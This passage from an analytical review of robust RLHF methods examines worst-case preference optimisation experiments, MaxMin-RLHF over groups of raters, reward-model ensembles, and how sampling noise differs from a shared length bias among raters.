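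The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three answers each, arranged in a cycle with one small margin and two large ones. When the training and test radius were the same, the robust policy had a better worst case than the non-robust one on every prompt. The gain was 0.016 at a radius of 0.1, 0.031 at 0.2 and 0.049 at 0.4, which was 91% to 97% of the possible improvement. But the policy trained at 0.4 did worse on average than the non-robust one when the test radius was only 0.05 or 0.1. Ahmed and colleagues say the adversary cannot reverse the large margins, but by their formula a budget of 0.2 is enough to reverse the smallest of them.

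In the second experiment, policies chose among eight continuations for each of 8,000 film reviews. One simulated group of raters liked detailed writing, another concise writing and a third balanced writing, and the estimated table was the average of the three groups' preferences. The researchers then drew 600 altered tables per setting and counted how often people would prefer the robust policy's choices to the non-robust policy's. In the main results, this share was between 77% and 99%. It was highest for the smallest training radius, so using a larger radius to make the policy more cautious brought no benefit. A separate test that changed the mix of groups gave similar figures.

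These shares are less impressive than they look. They measure how often the robust policy wins but not by how much, and ties count as wins, so a policy identical to its rival would score 100%. The altered tables were also drawn at random, whereas the method is meant to protect against the worst one.

The third experiment was the closest to ordinary practice. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a small model as the source of preferences. Three other language models then compared the robust policy's summaries with the non-robust policy's on 1,000 posts:

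| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the robust policy won five times and tied once. No single radius was best for all the judges. Results were weaker when the training preferences came from a conventional reward model. The robust policy scored from 46.2% to 76.4% in those twelve comparisons, clearly winning eight, tying three and losing one.

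This is encouraging because the judges weren't used in training. But they are language models, and their preferences may differ from people's. The comparison also doesn't isolate the worst-case rule, because the robust method trains its opponent separately, while the other method uses a mixture of the policy and the reference model as its opponent. Some of the gain could come from the better opponent.

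### A minimum over groups of people

Some methods take a minimum over people instead of over candidate accounts of one person's preferences. In MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers learn separate reward models for groups of people with different preferences, then train the policy to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. Ahmed and colleagues cite it among robust alignment methods, alongside work on errors in the data, but it takes the minimum for a different reason.

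Suppose 90% of users like detailed answers and 10% like short ones:

| Style | Reward for those who like detail | Reward for those who like brevity | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.91** | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.6** |
| Short | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.2 |

Averaging serves the majority and leaves one user in ten with almost nothing. Maximizing the minimum raises that user from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers each of the others by 0.4. People can dispute whether this is fair, but the users who benefit certainly exist.

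If the same numbers describe one woman, who likes detail with a probability of 90%, the medium answer gives her a 90% chance of losing 0.4 and a 10% chance of gaining 0.5, so her expected loss is 0.31. Nobody else benefits from her loss, because the worst-off "group" is only a hypothesis about her that is probably false.

An experiment in which MaxMin-RLHF improves the result for the worst-off group shows that the method works as intended for groups, but not that optimizing for the worst case is better for one person when the AI is unsure what she wants. Testing that would require a comparison in which each person has one true set of preferences and the researchers score the policy against it.

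Ordinary ensembles can't replace the separate reward models either. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and 30% the other, all five members will learn from the pooled data that raters prefer the first answer 70% of the time. Because their predictions match, taking the minimum over the ensemble doesn't protect the minority. For the same reason, random flips are a poor substitute for human disagreement, some of which reflects lasting differences in what people want.

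### Random and systematic error

A set of plausible preferences can be large enough to cover sampling noise but much too small to cover a bias that raters share. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two answers in 60% of 10,000 comparisons, but would prefer it only 45% of the time if they didn't mistake length for quality. The standard error of the 60% is about half a percentage point, so a radius of 0.0002 in Ahmed and colleagues' formula is enough to cover the usual 95% range. Covering the unbiased 45% takes a radius of about 0.046, more than 200 times as large. Collecting more data shrinks the radius needed for sampling noise but not the radius needed for the bias.

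Designers could choose the larger radius, but they would have to know roughly how strong the bias is, which already requires a bias model. The larger radius would also let the adversary reverse any other single preference of up to about 65%, even a correct one. If designers can identify the length bias, they would do better to correct it directly.

A direct test of the two rules under systematic error needs labels from a rater with a known bias and a judge without it. Singha's paper comes closest. Its main text describes one of the three simulated annotators as consistently drawn to the traps, but its appendix gives all three only random errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments show how training exaggerates a real but slight human tendency. But there is no unbiased version of their human data to compare with, so nobody can tell how much of the raters' preference for long summaries was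 a mistake.

Such a test should also vary the kind of data the members learn from. If some learned from choices and others from stated prices or from weights that people gave after seeing the full range of options, their disagreement could reveal errors that changing only the random seed can't.
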